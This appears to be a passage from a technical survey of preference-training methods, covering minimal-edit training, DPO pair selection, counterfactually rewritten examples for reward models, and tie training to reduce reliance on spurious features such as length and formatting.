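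Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, train without the ratio. They wanted a model to follow instructions about its reasoning, such as to reason in Chinese or without commas. An editor (a program or GPT-5) finds the first place where the reasoning breaks the instruction and replaces as little as possible, on average fewer than two tokens. The model continues from the corrected text, and the process repeats until the whole response complies. Training then raises the probability of only the replacement tokens and penalizes drift from the starting model elsewhere. The next table gives results for Qwen3-32B.

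| Training | Follows familiar kinds of instruction | Follows new kinds | Solves olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| Imitating whole edited responses | 40% | 5% | 61% |
| Imitating whole GPT-5 responses | 92% | 63% | 43% |
| Reinforcement learning on compliance | 64% | 30% | 60% |
| Edited tokens only, fixed dataset | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| Edited tokens only, new edits during training | 97% | 34% | 59% |

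The second and fifth rows use the same responses and differ mainly in which tokens the model learns from. Restricting training to the edited tokens raised compliance from 40% to 87%, and it still beat imitating the whole responses without the drift penalty. Imitating GPT-5's complete answers also taught compliance, but mathematical accuracy fell by 18 points. Yakovleva and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between how GPT-5 and Qwen reason.

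This is the clearest evidence that confining the training signal to an edit can teach an intended change with few side effects. It is not evidence about preference pairs, because a DPO version was left to future work. There were also only six kinds of familiar instructions, and compliance with them is much easier to check than whether an answer is helpful or true.

### How large a difference is worth having

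*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) questions whether close pairs should be the goal. The researchers ranked five responses to each prompt by a reward model's scores. When they kept the worst response as the rejected one and changed the chosen one from a low-ranked response to the best, the trained model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%.

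A separate comparison kept the chosen responses the same and widened the quality gap by replacing the rejected ones. That added only 0.8 points in one case and 1.4 in the other, while using better chosen responses with a similar gap added 7.1 and 8.7. This is mildly encouraging for minimally edited pairs, since a small quality gap seems to do little harm if the chosen response is good. But a strong chosen response is not always enough, as the harm done by the Stronger Preferred data shows.

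*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* attaches more importance to the gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses. Its experiments also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model Pan and colleagues used, and trained it on 21 datasets, each pairing the answers of a larger Qwen model with those of a smaller one. Performance rose with the gap until it reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Once the chosen responses were about as good as the trained model's own, improving them further made little difference. Training with a 3-billion-parameter model's answers as chosen and a 1.5-billion-parameter model's as rejected raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 data, which relied on much stronger models and GPT-4o as a judge, raised it to 63.0.

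Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Pan and colleagues' main results come from AlpacaEval, where a model judges open-ended answers. The same improvement in chosen responses added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval but only 1.1 on school mathematics problems and 3.4 on MMLU.

However, training on pairs that differed in quality made the model worse when the chosen answers came from a 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. The probabilities of both responses fell. The paper suggests that the model was learning to avoid good answers, because even the rejected ones were much better than its own.

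The bold-section experiment in the same paper shows that a model can react strongly to a small, consistent difference. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally wrote 5.9 bold sections per response. After DPO on pairs that preferred three sections to two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference cut the number to 1.1, and pairs with three sections on both sides left it at 6.1. The model learned the intended direction, but the pairs set no upper limit. An unintended difference that remains after a small edit, such as a few extra words in every revision, could grow in the same way.

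A mathematical argument in *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) offers a way to choose between large and small differences. If the chosen responses come from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the developer wants to reach a target policy $\pi^*$, DPO gets there when the rejected responses follow

$$\pi_l(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

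If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the target policy should write a certain response twice as often as the starting model does, that response should be only 7% rarer among the rejected responses than among the chosen ones, apart from the normalising constant. A response that the target policy should write as often as before should be equally common in both. The differences between chosen and rejected responses need to match the change the developer wants, and for a typical $\beta$ they can be slight. However, a developer doesn't know the target policy, and detecting such slight differences takes many pairs.

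Developers who need a dependable signal have instead made the chosen and rejected responses differ more. *Olmo 3* reports little success at first with pairs judged by a GPT model. Its developers suspected that the two responses were on average too alike in quality, because most of the models writing them were very capable, so they deliberately lowered the quality of the rejected responses. They also paired answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from one of 0.6 billion parameters. Larger models write longer answers, so those pairs favoured length as well as quality.

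## Can rewritten examples teach a reward model which differences to ignore?

Training a policy with DPO on two closely matched responses can make it less likely to write either one, but a reward model can learn from such pairs without that side effect. *Counterfactual augmentation* adds rewritten examples to the training data, each changing one property and keeping the rest as constant as possible. In text classification, this made models rely less on irrelevant words. It has also improved reward models' benchmark scores, but the results depend on how developers label the rewritten responses, and some attempts have overcorrected.

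### Film reviews with the verdict reversed

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to edit film reviews. Each worker revised a positive or negative review so that the opposite label applied, keeping it coherent and making only necessary changes. One worker changed the description of a scene from "worst ever" to "wildest ever" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. A revision took about five minutes and cost 65 cents.

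Irrelevant words then appear equally often with both labels. In the original reviews, "romantic" appeared more often in positive reviews and "horror" in negative ones, and simple classifiers learned both associations. An editor who reverses the verdict in a review of a horror film keeps the word "horror", so the combined data contain it in one negative review and one positive one. The table shows the accuracy of a linear classifier and BERT on original and revised test reviews.

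| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

Including revisions in the training data, without increasing its size, raised the linear classifier's accuracy on revised reviews by 33 points and lowered it on original ones by 1.4 points. The gain overstates the benefit, because training on revisions also exposes the model to how these workers revise. Reviews and posts from other sources are a fairer test, and on these, BERT trained on originals and revisions beat BERT trained on originals alone by 5.1 points on Amazon reviews, 3.6 on Twitter and 4.1 on Yelp.

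Kaushik and colleagues also edited pairs of sentences for a task in which a model decides whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A network that saw only the hypothesis was right 60.2% of the time after training on ordinary data, but only 44.0% after training on an equally large set that included revisions. Always guessing the most common label would be right 34.7% of the time. Revising the premise gives the same hypothesis several different labels, so the hypothesis alone is no longer enough to predict the label.

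Edits like these can also serve as tests. A *contrast set* (Gardner et al., 2020) is a group of test examples that experts have altered slightly, usually enough to change the right answer. A model that relies on a shortcut tends to repeat its old answer. The linear classifier scored 51.0% on the revised reviews, no better than guessing, which showed that it relied on a shortcut. RM-Bench applies the same idea to reward models by making one-word changes to correct answers.

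### What the editors leave alone

The process that cancels out "horror" can also cancel out features that matter. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) models an edit as a shift $z$ in a text's features, so that an example with features $x$ and label $+1$ becomes one with features $x+z$ and label $-1$. Ideally, the shift changes every core feature and no spurious one. In practice, several core features may indicate the label, and workers who rely on simple patterns may change only a few of them.

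Suppose a review's adjectives and its star rating both reveal the verdict, and editors change only the adjectives to reverse it. The star rating then agrees with the label in every original review and disagrees with it in every revised one. In the combined data, the rating no longer predicts the label, so a model learns to ignore it. Kaushik and colleagues' data suggest that partial edits are common. They gave each review to two workers, and the places the two edited overlapped by only 25.5% on average. The overlap ranged from 41.6% in the shortest reviews to 16.2% in the longest.

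Edits can also create new patterns. When workers changed a hypothesis so that it contradicted the premise instead of following from it, "no" was among the ten words they inserted most often. A model trained on these edits could learn that "no" signals a contradiction.

Larger edits may therefore work better than minimal ones. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write revisions that resemble the original review but change more of it than minimal edits do. In some settings, classifiers trained on these revisions did better than classifiers trained on revisions written by people.

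### Labelling a rewritten response

Unlike the label on a film review, a preference label applies to a pair of responses. A developer who rewrites one response must therefore decide how the new version compares with another response, usually without asking a judge again.

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reuses existing responses with different prompts instead of rewriting them. For each prompt, the method takes the chosen and rejected responses from two other prompts picked at random. It labels both of the prompt's own responses as better than each of the four borrowed ones, which gives eight new pairs. It labels any two borrowed responses as a tie, which gives six more.

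The eight pairs balance every feature that doesn't depend on the prompt. Each response in the dataset is chosen four times under its own prompt and rejected four times under other prompts, so the average difference in length or bold text is zero. Adding such pairs tends to shrink the weight on these features, because it adds variation in them that is unrelated to the label. But the pairs also balance good qualities that don't depend on the prompt, such as clear grammar, so the method may weaken the reward for those too.

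Many of the new pairs are too easy to teach a reward model anything. Liu and colleagues therefore took a random half and kept only the pairs for which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This turned 700,000 pairs into 2.4 million training examples. To test the method, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses in the training data. When the resulting reward models were used to pick the best of several answers, the one trained with RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary one.

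Crome, a method from Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, changes the answers themselves. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, first lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factuality or clarity. It then rewrites an answer to be better or worse in one of them, and the better version counts as chosen. A clearer answer may also come out longer, so Crome adds ties that place the same two answers under an unrelated question, where neither is useful. For a tie in which one answer leads the other by $\Delta$, the loss is

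$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal and rises to 1.13 at a lead of 2.

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) deal only with length. They sampled 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite responses to match the length of the other response in the pair while keeping the same content. A reference reward model then compared the length-matched versions. If matching the lengths reversed the model's choice in more than half the comparisons, they classed the pair as length-biased, as they did for 47% of pairs. For each of these pairs, they labeled the shorter response as better than the shortened version of the longer one. They also added pairs in which an original response is preferred to a version of similar length with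 worse content.

The next table applies these rules to invented answers about whether 91 is prime.

| Kind of pair | Question | Response A | Response B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM, borrowed response | Is 91 prime? | "Yes. Prime." | A neatly bulleted soup recipe | A is better |
| RRM, neutral | Is 91 prime? | A neatly bulleted soup recipe | A one-line weather report | Tie |
| Crome, worse in factuality | Is 91 prime? | "No, 91 is 7 × 13." | "No, 91 is 7 × 12." | A is better |
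| Crome, neutral | How do I descale a kettle? | "No, 91 is 7 × 13." | "No, 91 is 7 × 12." | Tie |
| Kim and colleagues, same content at a new length | Is 91 prime? | "No, 91 is 7 × 13." | "Yes, 91 is prime.", cut down from a long paragraph | A is better |
| Kim and colleagues, new content at a similar length | Is 91 prime? | "No, 91 is 7 × 13." | "No, 91 has other factors." | A is better |

In the first row, a wrong answer counts as better because it at least addresses the question. RRM therefore teaches relevance but still depends on the original pairs to teach correctness. In the fifth row, the label comes from the reference reward model's scores rather than from people. If that model misjudges quality when lengths are equal, the training data will include its mistakes.

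### Always marking the biased version as worse

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how often reward models disagreed with people about length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, then used a simpler rule to retrain the models. They took training pairs in which neither response showed a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and left the chosen response unedited and labeled as better. To add jargon, for example, GPT-4o might rewrite "Yes. Prime." as "Yes, 91 is irreducible over the integers". They mixed in examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data from drifting too far from ordinary use.

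Average miscalibration, the rate at which the models disagreed with the human majority, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people preferred the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. RewardBench scores barely changed. GPT-4o also wrote the test pairs, so the improvement may be smaller on jargon or vague writing from other sources.

The change varied widely around the average from feature to feature. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before retraining, the models already chose sycophantic answers less often than people did, and structured answers about as often, so training them against both features moved them further from human preferences.

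This rule predictably leads to overcorrection. If every added pair has jargon only in the rejected response, a lower score for jargon always fits those pairs better, however low the score already is. Ties would instead pull a feature's effect towards zero, but people are not always indifferent to a feature, as their preference for structured answers showed. A developer who wants to match human preferences therefore has to measure them for each feature before deciding whether to raise or lower its score.

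### Edits as a test during training

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, avoid the labelling problem by never training on the edited responses. Fixed rules strip Markdown from the chosen response, cut repetition, shorten it or tone down confident phrases. For mathematics and code, the rules must leave every number intact. The method then checks how much each edit changes the chosen response's lead over the rejected one:

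$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|m - m_k| + \mu\,\frac{F}{K}, \qquad w = \max(0.1,\ 1-s).$$

Here $m$ is the original lead, $m_k$ the lead after edit $k$, $F$ the number of the $K$ edits that reverse the preference, and $\mu$ the penalty for a reversal. If removing the bullets from the 42-word answer about 91 cuts its lead from 2 to 1.4, then $s$ is 0.6 and the pair gets 40% of its usual weight in training.

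The method recalculates these weights throughout training because a model's shortcuts change as it learns. Weights calculated once, before training, gave an RM-Bench accuracy of 66.4%, below the 69.0% from ordinary training. Updating them throughout training gave 73.1%. When Liu and colleagues also trained on the edited responses as if they were new preference pairs, the average over three benchmarks fell from 74.9% to 74.4%, or to 73.8% when those pairs counted for more. Both were still higher than the average for ordinary training.

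On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer is more elaborate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Accuracy on easy pairs barely changed, so the method did not just replace a preference for elaborate answers with one for plain answers. But random guessing would score 50%, and the best Skywork model does far better.

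Rules like these only test for the surface cues that someone thought to include. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for a reward model's mistakes directly. Their method, REFORM, starts with a policy that writes good responses. At each step it picks, from the policy's most likely next tokens, one that lowers the reward model's score, which should produce a good response with a low score. A second policy, trained on reversed labels, produces bad responses with high scores in the same way. REFORM then adds the responses that reverse the reward model's ranking to the training data, with corrected labels.

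They did this for the 5% of pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently. This enlarged the HH training set from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, whereas RRM enlarged it to 340,296. They then altered the test responses by padding them or by repeating, capitalising or misspelling harmful words. On average, these changes reduced accuracy less for REFORM than for RRM or ordinary training, although REFORM did slightly worse with capitals. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Each test set had 512 pairs, so both drops could be due to chance.

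### Results on shared benchmarks

Four of the methods have average scores on RewardBench, a general test of whether reward models pick the better response.

| Method | Base model | Ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM, as first reported | Gemma-2-9B | 80.6% | 84.2% |
| RRM, rerun by Srivastava and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 81.2% | 82.5% |
| Crome | Gemma-2-9B | 81.2% | 87.8% |
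| DynaCF | Qwen3-4B | 83.2% | 85.5% |
| DynaCF | Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 87.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | OpenLLaMA-3B | 48.6% | 50.6% |

Only Crome and the rerun of RRM used the same base model and original data. Crome led by 5.3 points with models that read both responses together. With models that score each response separately, it led by 2.0 points. Most of that lead came from safety and reasoning questions, and RRM did better in three of six comparisons on the subset of difficult chat questions.

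Some of Crome's advantage over RRM probably comes from Gemini's judgement about what makes an answer better, which shapes each Crome pair. RRM uses no outside model. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with a weaker open model, Gemma-3-27B, Crome's lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points. Crome is clearly more accurate overall, but irrelevant changes reduce its accuracy only slightly less than they reduce RRM's. On reWordBench, which alters prompts and responses in ways that should not change which response is better, Crome's accuracy was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, and RRM's was 21.5% lower.

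Kim and colleagues' retraining largely removed their reward model's bias towards length, but left the model performing at about chance. On Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred a clearly shorter response, the baseline model agreed with people 24.9% of the time and the retrained model 49.3%, where chance is 50%. On RewardBench, accuracy fell from 71.8% to 49.1% on chat and rose from 33.4% to 52.9% on safety, so both ended near chance. They describe this as more balanced performance, but there is little sign that the model learned to judge content once it stopped relying on length.

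Policies trained on the new reward models nevertheless improved. With the reward model from Kim and colleagues, a policy's length-controlled win rate against a Llama 2 chat model was 37.2%, compared with 19.0% with the baseline reward model, and its answers were about half as long. The retrained reward model may have learned to give filler lower scores, which would help a wordy policy even if it barely improved the RewardBench score. With RRM, a DPO policy's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, and its answers became 29% shorter.

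The two studies that tested neutral pairs got different results on how much they help. Removing neutral pairs lowered the RRM policy's win rate only from 52.5% to 51.7%, and slightly raised its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Srivastava and colleagues found that Crome did better with every kind of neutral pair they tried than with none. This may be because RRM's other pairs already balance features such as length, whereas Crome's rewrites introduce side effects that only the neutral pairs offset.

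### What developers must know and what rewriting leaves behind

| Method | What the developer must know or have | What may remain in the data |
|---|---|---|
| RRM | Prompts different enough to make borrowed responses irrelevant | The confounded differences in the original pairs |
| Crome | A language model that can name the qualities that matter | Side effects of each rewrite, and any quality missing from the list |
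| Kim and colleagues | That length is the problem, and a usable reference reward model | Content lost or added when the length changes |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Which features to discourage, and what people think of them | GPT-4o's style on the rejected side |
| DynaCF | Rules for removing each surface cue | Cues that no rule covers |
| REFORM | One policy that writes reliably good responses and one that writes reliably bad ones | Wrong labels when a policy fails to do so |

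A rewriter's style is easy to detect. BERT could tell Kaushik and colleagues' revised reviews from the originals 77.3% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. This did little harm because half the revised reviews were positive and half negative, so knowing that a review had been edited didn't help predict its label. In the retraining data from Bharadwaj and colleagues, however, GPT-4o's rewrite is always the rejected response, so a reward model could fit those pairs by penalising GPT-4o's phrasing instead of jargon or vagueness. Crome uses rewrites both as improved chosen responses and as worsened rejected ones, which makes the rewriter's style less useful for predicting which response was chosen.

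Changes in content are harder to rule out. Srivastava and colleagues tried labelling an answer and its paraphrase as a tie, but warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change the qualities that matter, making the tie label wrong. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to catch such changes, and it rejected under 1% of about 945,000 rewrites. Either GPT-4o-mini almost always followed its instructions, or the classifier missed many of the failures. Human checks on a random sample of the accepted rewrites would help show which.

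## What is gained by training on pairs of equally good responses?

RRM and Crome use ties as one of several components in training a reward model. Moya and colleagues propose *tie training*, which relies on ties alone and also works with DPO. Developers collect pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, label one response in each pair as "better" by a coin flip, and mix these pairs into the ordinary preference data without changing the loss. In controlled tests, tie training made models depend much less on spurious features. But it only works as intended if someone can tell when two responses are equally good.

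### Why random labels shrink a score gap

Random labels favour each response equally often, but they still push a model towards giving equally good responses the same score. This happens because the loss has a larger gradient when the model is confidently wrong than when it is confidently right. Suppose two answers are equally correct, but the model gives the longer one a lead of 2, and so assigns an 88% probability to the label favouring it. If the label does favour the longer answer, the gradient raises the lead with a strength of only 0.12. If the label favours the shorter answer, the gradient lowers the lead with a strength of 0.88. The average effect is a downward push of 0.38. At a lead of zero, the two pushes are equal and cancel.

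Because the two responses in a tie are equally good, training on it changes only the weights of the features that differ between them. Developers don't need to know which features those are, but they have to label the ties fairly. If the longer response won more often, the ties would teach a preference for length. Developers still need ordinary pairs, since ties contain no information about which responses are good.

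Training with DPO on two responses that mean nearly the same thing can make both less likely, as the refusal experiment showed. Balanced labels should reduce this risk. If the data include a tied pair in both orders, the two gradients cancel exactly as long as the responses have equal implicit rewards. With one random label per tie, the gradients cancel only on average over many ties.

### How much of the spurious weight remains

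Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, $v$ the variance of the spurious differences in those pairs, and $v_{\text{tie}}$ their variance in the ties. In the linear model with small leads, and with the variance spread evenly across the spurious features, Moya and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{|\theta_{\text{spurious}}|\ \text{with ties}}{|\theta_{\text{spurious}}|\ \text{without ties}} \le \frac{\alpha v}{\alpha v + (1-\alpha)\,v_{\text{tie}}}.$$

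If 70% of the pairs are ordinary and the ties have five times the variance, the bound is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 5), or about 0.32. If the ties had the same variance as ordinary pairs, the bound would rise to 0.70. The contrast within the ties therefore matters as much as their number. Simulations with linear models closely followed the formula at a variance ratio of 5.

The general proof assumes that adding ties doesn't indirectly strengthen the pull towards spurious features. With a single spurious feature, solving the equations for the final weights gives the bound without that assumption. The next table shows the results for the earlier example of quality and length, which have a correlation of 0.6, using the same 70% share and variance ratio of 5.

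| Ordinary pairs | Quality weight, without ties | Quality weight, with ties | Length weight, without ties | Length weight, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges follow quality alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Judges also lean towards length | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Model reads quality with noise | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Penalty on large weights | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

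Training on ties, or pairs of equally good responses, does no harm when the model gives length no weight to begin with. When the judges favour longer responses, ties remove most of the preference for length that the model would otherwise learn and return some of the weight to quality. When the model's measure of quality is noisy, ties reduce the weight on length but don't make that measure more accurate. The model then makes worse predictions on data like the training set, where length was a useful clue.

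The two responses don't have to be exactly equal. In another simulation, Moya and colleagues let the tied items differ slightly in their core features, with a variance of 0.1 compared with 5 for the spurious ones, and the spurious weights still fell sharply. Carelessly chosen ties do more harm. In the example of the judges who favour longer answers, if the "tied" answers differ in quality as much as ordinary pairs do, random labels reduce the weight on quality to 0.64 instead of raising it to 0.96.

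### The hotel experiment

To test the method on a language model, Moya and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct choose between two hotels based on their descriptions. Price, distance, star rating and suitable amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, including street number, building age and lobby size, had no effect on quality but had a correlation of 0.99 with it in training. They trained the model with DPO on 5,000 ordinary pairs, then tested it on three sets of 2,000 pairs, with the correlation kept in the first, removed in the second and reversed in the third.

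Tie training added about 2,100 pairs of nearly equal hotels, so that ties made up 30% of the data. In the informative ties, one hotel, chosen at random, had the most attractive irrelevant details and the other had the least attractive. The control was a less informative kind of tie, in which the irrelevant details followed the small remaining difference in quality. In two mixtures, most of the ties were of this less informative kind.

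| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With less informative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With ties, 10% of them informative | 90.8% | 84.1% | 81.7% |
| With ties, 25% of them informative | 89.4% | 83.4% | 83.2% |
| With informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Training on the informative ties raised accuracy by 9 points with the correlation removed and by 22 points with it reversed, without reducing accuracy on familiar data. The less informative ties added just as much data but raised accuracy on the reversed test by 10 points less, so extra data can't explain the whole improvement. They still improved on ordinary training by 13 points, so even rough ties with little contrast may be worth having.

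With informative ties, the model did worst when the correlation was removed, which is hard to explain. It should have done worst when the correlation was reversed if it still relied on the irrelevant details, or best if it had learned to penalize them.

In a separate series of runs that varied the share of ties, accuracy on the reversed test rose from 64.1% without ties to 86.4% when half the data were ties. About half of that gain came from the first 10%. The standard deviation across five runs also fell, from 2.9 points to 0.9.

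Tie training also helped the small neural network whose accuracy under a reversed correlation had stayed at about 25%. When ties made up a quarter of the data, its accuracy reached about 70%. The benefit was small with few training pairs and became clear only as the training set grew. This fits the theory, because with few pairs most of the error comes from imprecise estimates, which ties don't address.

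### Slight preferences and aimed preferences

Instead of labeling nearly equal responses by coin flip, judges could look harder and decide which is slightly better. Correct labels would add some information about quality, and they would add less as the difference in quality shrinks. But the better response would still tend to have slightly more of the spurious feature, so these labels would separate quality from that feature less cleanly than coin flips do. Judges are also most likely to be swayed by a response's length or confidence when the call is close, and a small bias in their labels would train the model toward the preference the developer wants to remove.

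Another alternative is to train on *aimed preferences*, in which the better response deliberately has less of the spurious feature. Each aimed pair has a stronger effect than a tie. Suppose a model gives the longer answer a lead of 0.5. Ignoring the small effect of the quality difference, an aimed pair pushes the lead down with a strength of 0.62, and a tie does so with an average strength of 0.12. At a lead of 4, the strengths are 0.98 and 0.48.

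Developers can build pairs to counteract a feature only if they can name and measure it, and training on too many of these pairs can overcorrect, as the retraining against structure and sycophancy did. Ties make the model less sensitive to any feature that happens to differ between the two responses, and they have no further effect once the model is indifferent to it.

### Which ties are worth training on

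A follow-up by Moya and colleagues, *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), asks whether a few well-chosen ties can do the work of many. If $d$ is the difference in spurious features between two tied responses and $m$ is the lead that the model gives one of them, the average gradient from the tie is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\left(\frac{m}{2}\right) d.$$

If the model has no preference between two equally good responses, then $m = 0$ and training on the pair does not change the model. The more strongly the model prefers one of them, the larger the effect of training on the pair, though the effect levels off once the preference is strong.

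A large lead also suggests that the two responses differ in features the model relies on. If the spurious differences in the ties are normally distributed and vary in the same pattern as in ordinary pairs, the expected reduction in the model's reliance on spurious features is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the lead. A tie with a lead of 2 then reduces this reliance about 12 times as much, on average, as one with a lead of 0.5, but an individual tie can even increase it, because the other weights readjust during training.

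In the resulting method, a developer trains a model on the ordinary pairs, measures its lead on every available tie, keeps the ties with the largest leads in either direction, and trains a new model on the ordinary pairs plus those ties. This takes an extra training run, but scoring the ties requires only running the model on them. A more exact method, which estimates how each tie would change the trained weights, performed about as well on hotels and worse on emojis.

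The hotel task in *Selective Tie Learning* is a new version with a weaker correlation of 0.85, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. In the emoji task, the model had to prefer a safe response to an unsafe one. The researchers inserted small blue diamonds into both responses, usually more of them into the safe one, and made ties by removing every diamond from a copy of the safe response. Each task had 5,000 ordinary pairs. These are the accuracies with the correlation reversed:

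| Task | 500 ties picked at random | 500 ties with the largest leads |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On the hotel data, training on 300 selected ties worked better than training on 750 random ones. The advantage shrinks as more ties are selected and must disappear once all available ties are included. Selection therefore saves data and computation, but it can't do better than the full pool allows.

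A model that had learned to penalize emojis would also do well on a reversed test, so Moya and colleagues tested models on data in which the spurious features carry no information. The linear model's accuracy on this data was 71.0% without ties, 77.1% with 100 random ties and 80.2% with 100 selected ones, so the ties had removed the shortcut rather than reversing it. Accuracy on data like the training set fell from 86.0% to 84.2% when they used the whole pool.

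### Ties already present in the data

Sometimes many pairs in a dataset contain equally good responses, even though the labels mark one as better. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, found this while teaching language models new facts. They trained a model on texts containing the facts, then used DPO to make it answer questions about them more reliably. The chosen response was a reference answer, and the rejected one was the model's own answer.

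The model had already learned much of the material. On QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories, about two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct. On AToKE, which asks about facts that change over time, such as a footballer's club, 85% were. When the rejected answer was correct, it differed from the chosen one only in style, so DPO made correct answers less likely because of their length and wording.

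Yamamoto and Kawahara use a language model to judge whether each rejected answer is correct. If it is wrong, they train on the pair as usual. If it is correct, they swap the labels and give the pair a weight of

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the share of pairs whose rejected answer is wrong.

The illustration has five pairs, two with a factual difference and three ties that differ only in style. Suppose each pair contributes one unit of style to the first update, and each factual pair also contributes one unit of fact. The first update of ordinary DPO then contains 5 units of style and 2 of fact. With $p = 0.4$, the three ties are swapped and have a weight of 2/3, so style adds up to 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0, while the 2 units of fact remain. Randomly labeling the ties would cancel their style contributions on average, but leave 2 units of style from the factual pairs. Tie training then relies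 on the ties to shrink that remainder during later updates.

Exact cancellation requires two strong assumptions, namely that the lead in each pair is the sum of a factual part and a style part, and that the style part is the same in every pair. The second is plausible when one template produced all the chosen answers and one model all the rejected ones, but less so in a mixed dataset. The result also covers only the average gradient at the start of training, and the cancellation removes mean bias but not leakage.

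The balance shifts as the model learns. Suppose training has given the factual pairs a lead of $F$ from their content, every pair has the same style lead $S$, and $\beta = 1$. The model gets the factual pairs right with more confidence, so their influence falls, while the swapped pairs keep theirs. The two groups balance at $S = -F/2$, so the model comes to prefer the style of the rejected answers.

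On QuALITY, over 98% of rejected answers were longer than the chosen ones. The model's average answer grew from 28 words before DPO to 200 at the most accurate point in training and 382 at the end, when 14% of its answers exceeded 1,000 words. Many of the longest answers just repeated a sentence.

The method nevertheless improved accuracy. On AToKE it did so for all three models that Yamamoto and Kawahara tried:

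| Model | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accuracy before DPO | After ordinary DPO | After style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.8% | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 84.4% | 48.5% | 89.0% |
| Gemma4-E2B | 73.4% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 91.6% |

Ordinary DPO most harmed the two models whose rejected answers were mostly correct. Style-debiased DPO raised accuracy on QuALITY from 56.2% to 59.2%, although it averaged 58.6% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. SamPO, which corrects only for length, reached 57.3%. Ordinary DPO at the same learning rate, trained without the style-only pairs, reached 56.1%.

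It is less clear that cancelling style produced the gain. The swapped pairs also train the model to give its own correct answers, which could help by itself. On QuALITY, these pairs also changed the model's style considerably, because it began to recall the story before choosing an option, as the prompt had asked. Training with random labels on the style-only pairs would help separate these explanations, but Yamamoto and Kawahara did not try this.

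### Who decides that two responses are equally good?

In an online discussion of tie training, one reader suggested that changing the dataset to weaken a spurious correlation was a kind of cheating. The method's developers replied that tie training does change the dataset, but that this change is especially easy to make because nobody has to identify the spurious features or arrange for them to favor the worse response.

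The same reader asked about a harder case, in which ordinary labels come from quick judgements of what looks good and nobody can observe what is good. Developers could pay for more careful judgements and use those to find ties, but careful judges also make mistakes, often the same ones as quick judges. The developers agreed that training on ties can't take a model beyond the best judgement available. It can only reduce the model's reliance on features that impress quick judges but not careful ones.

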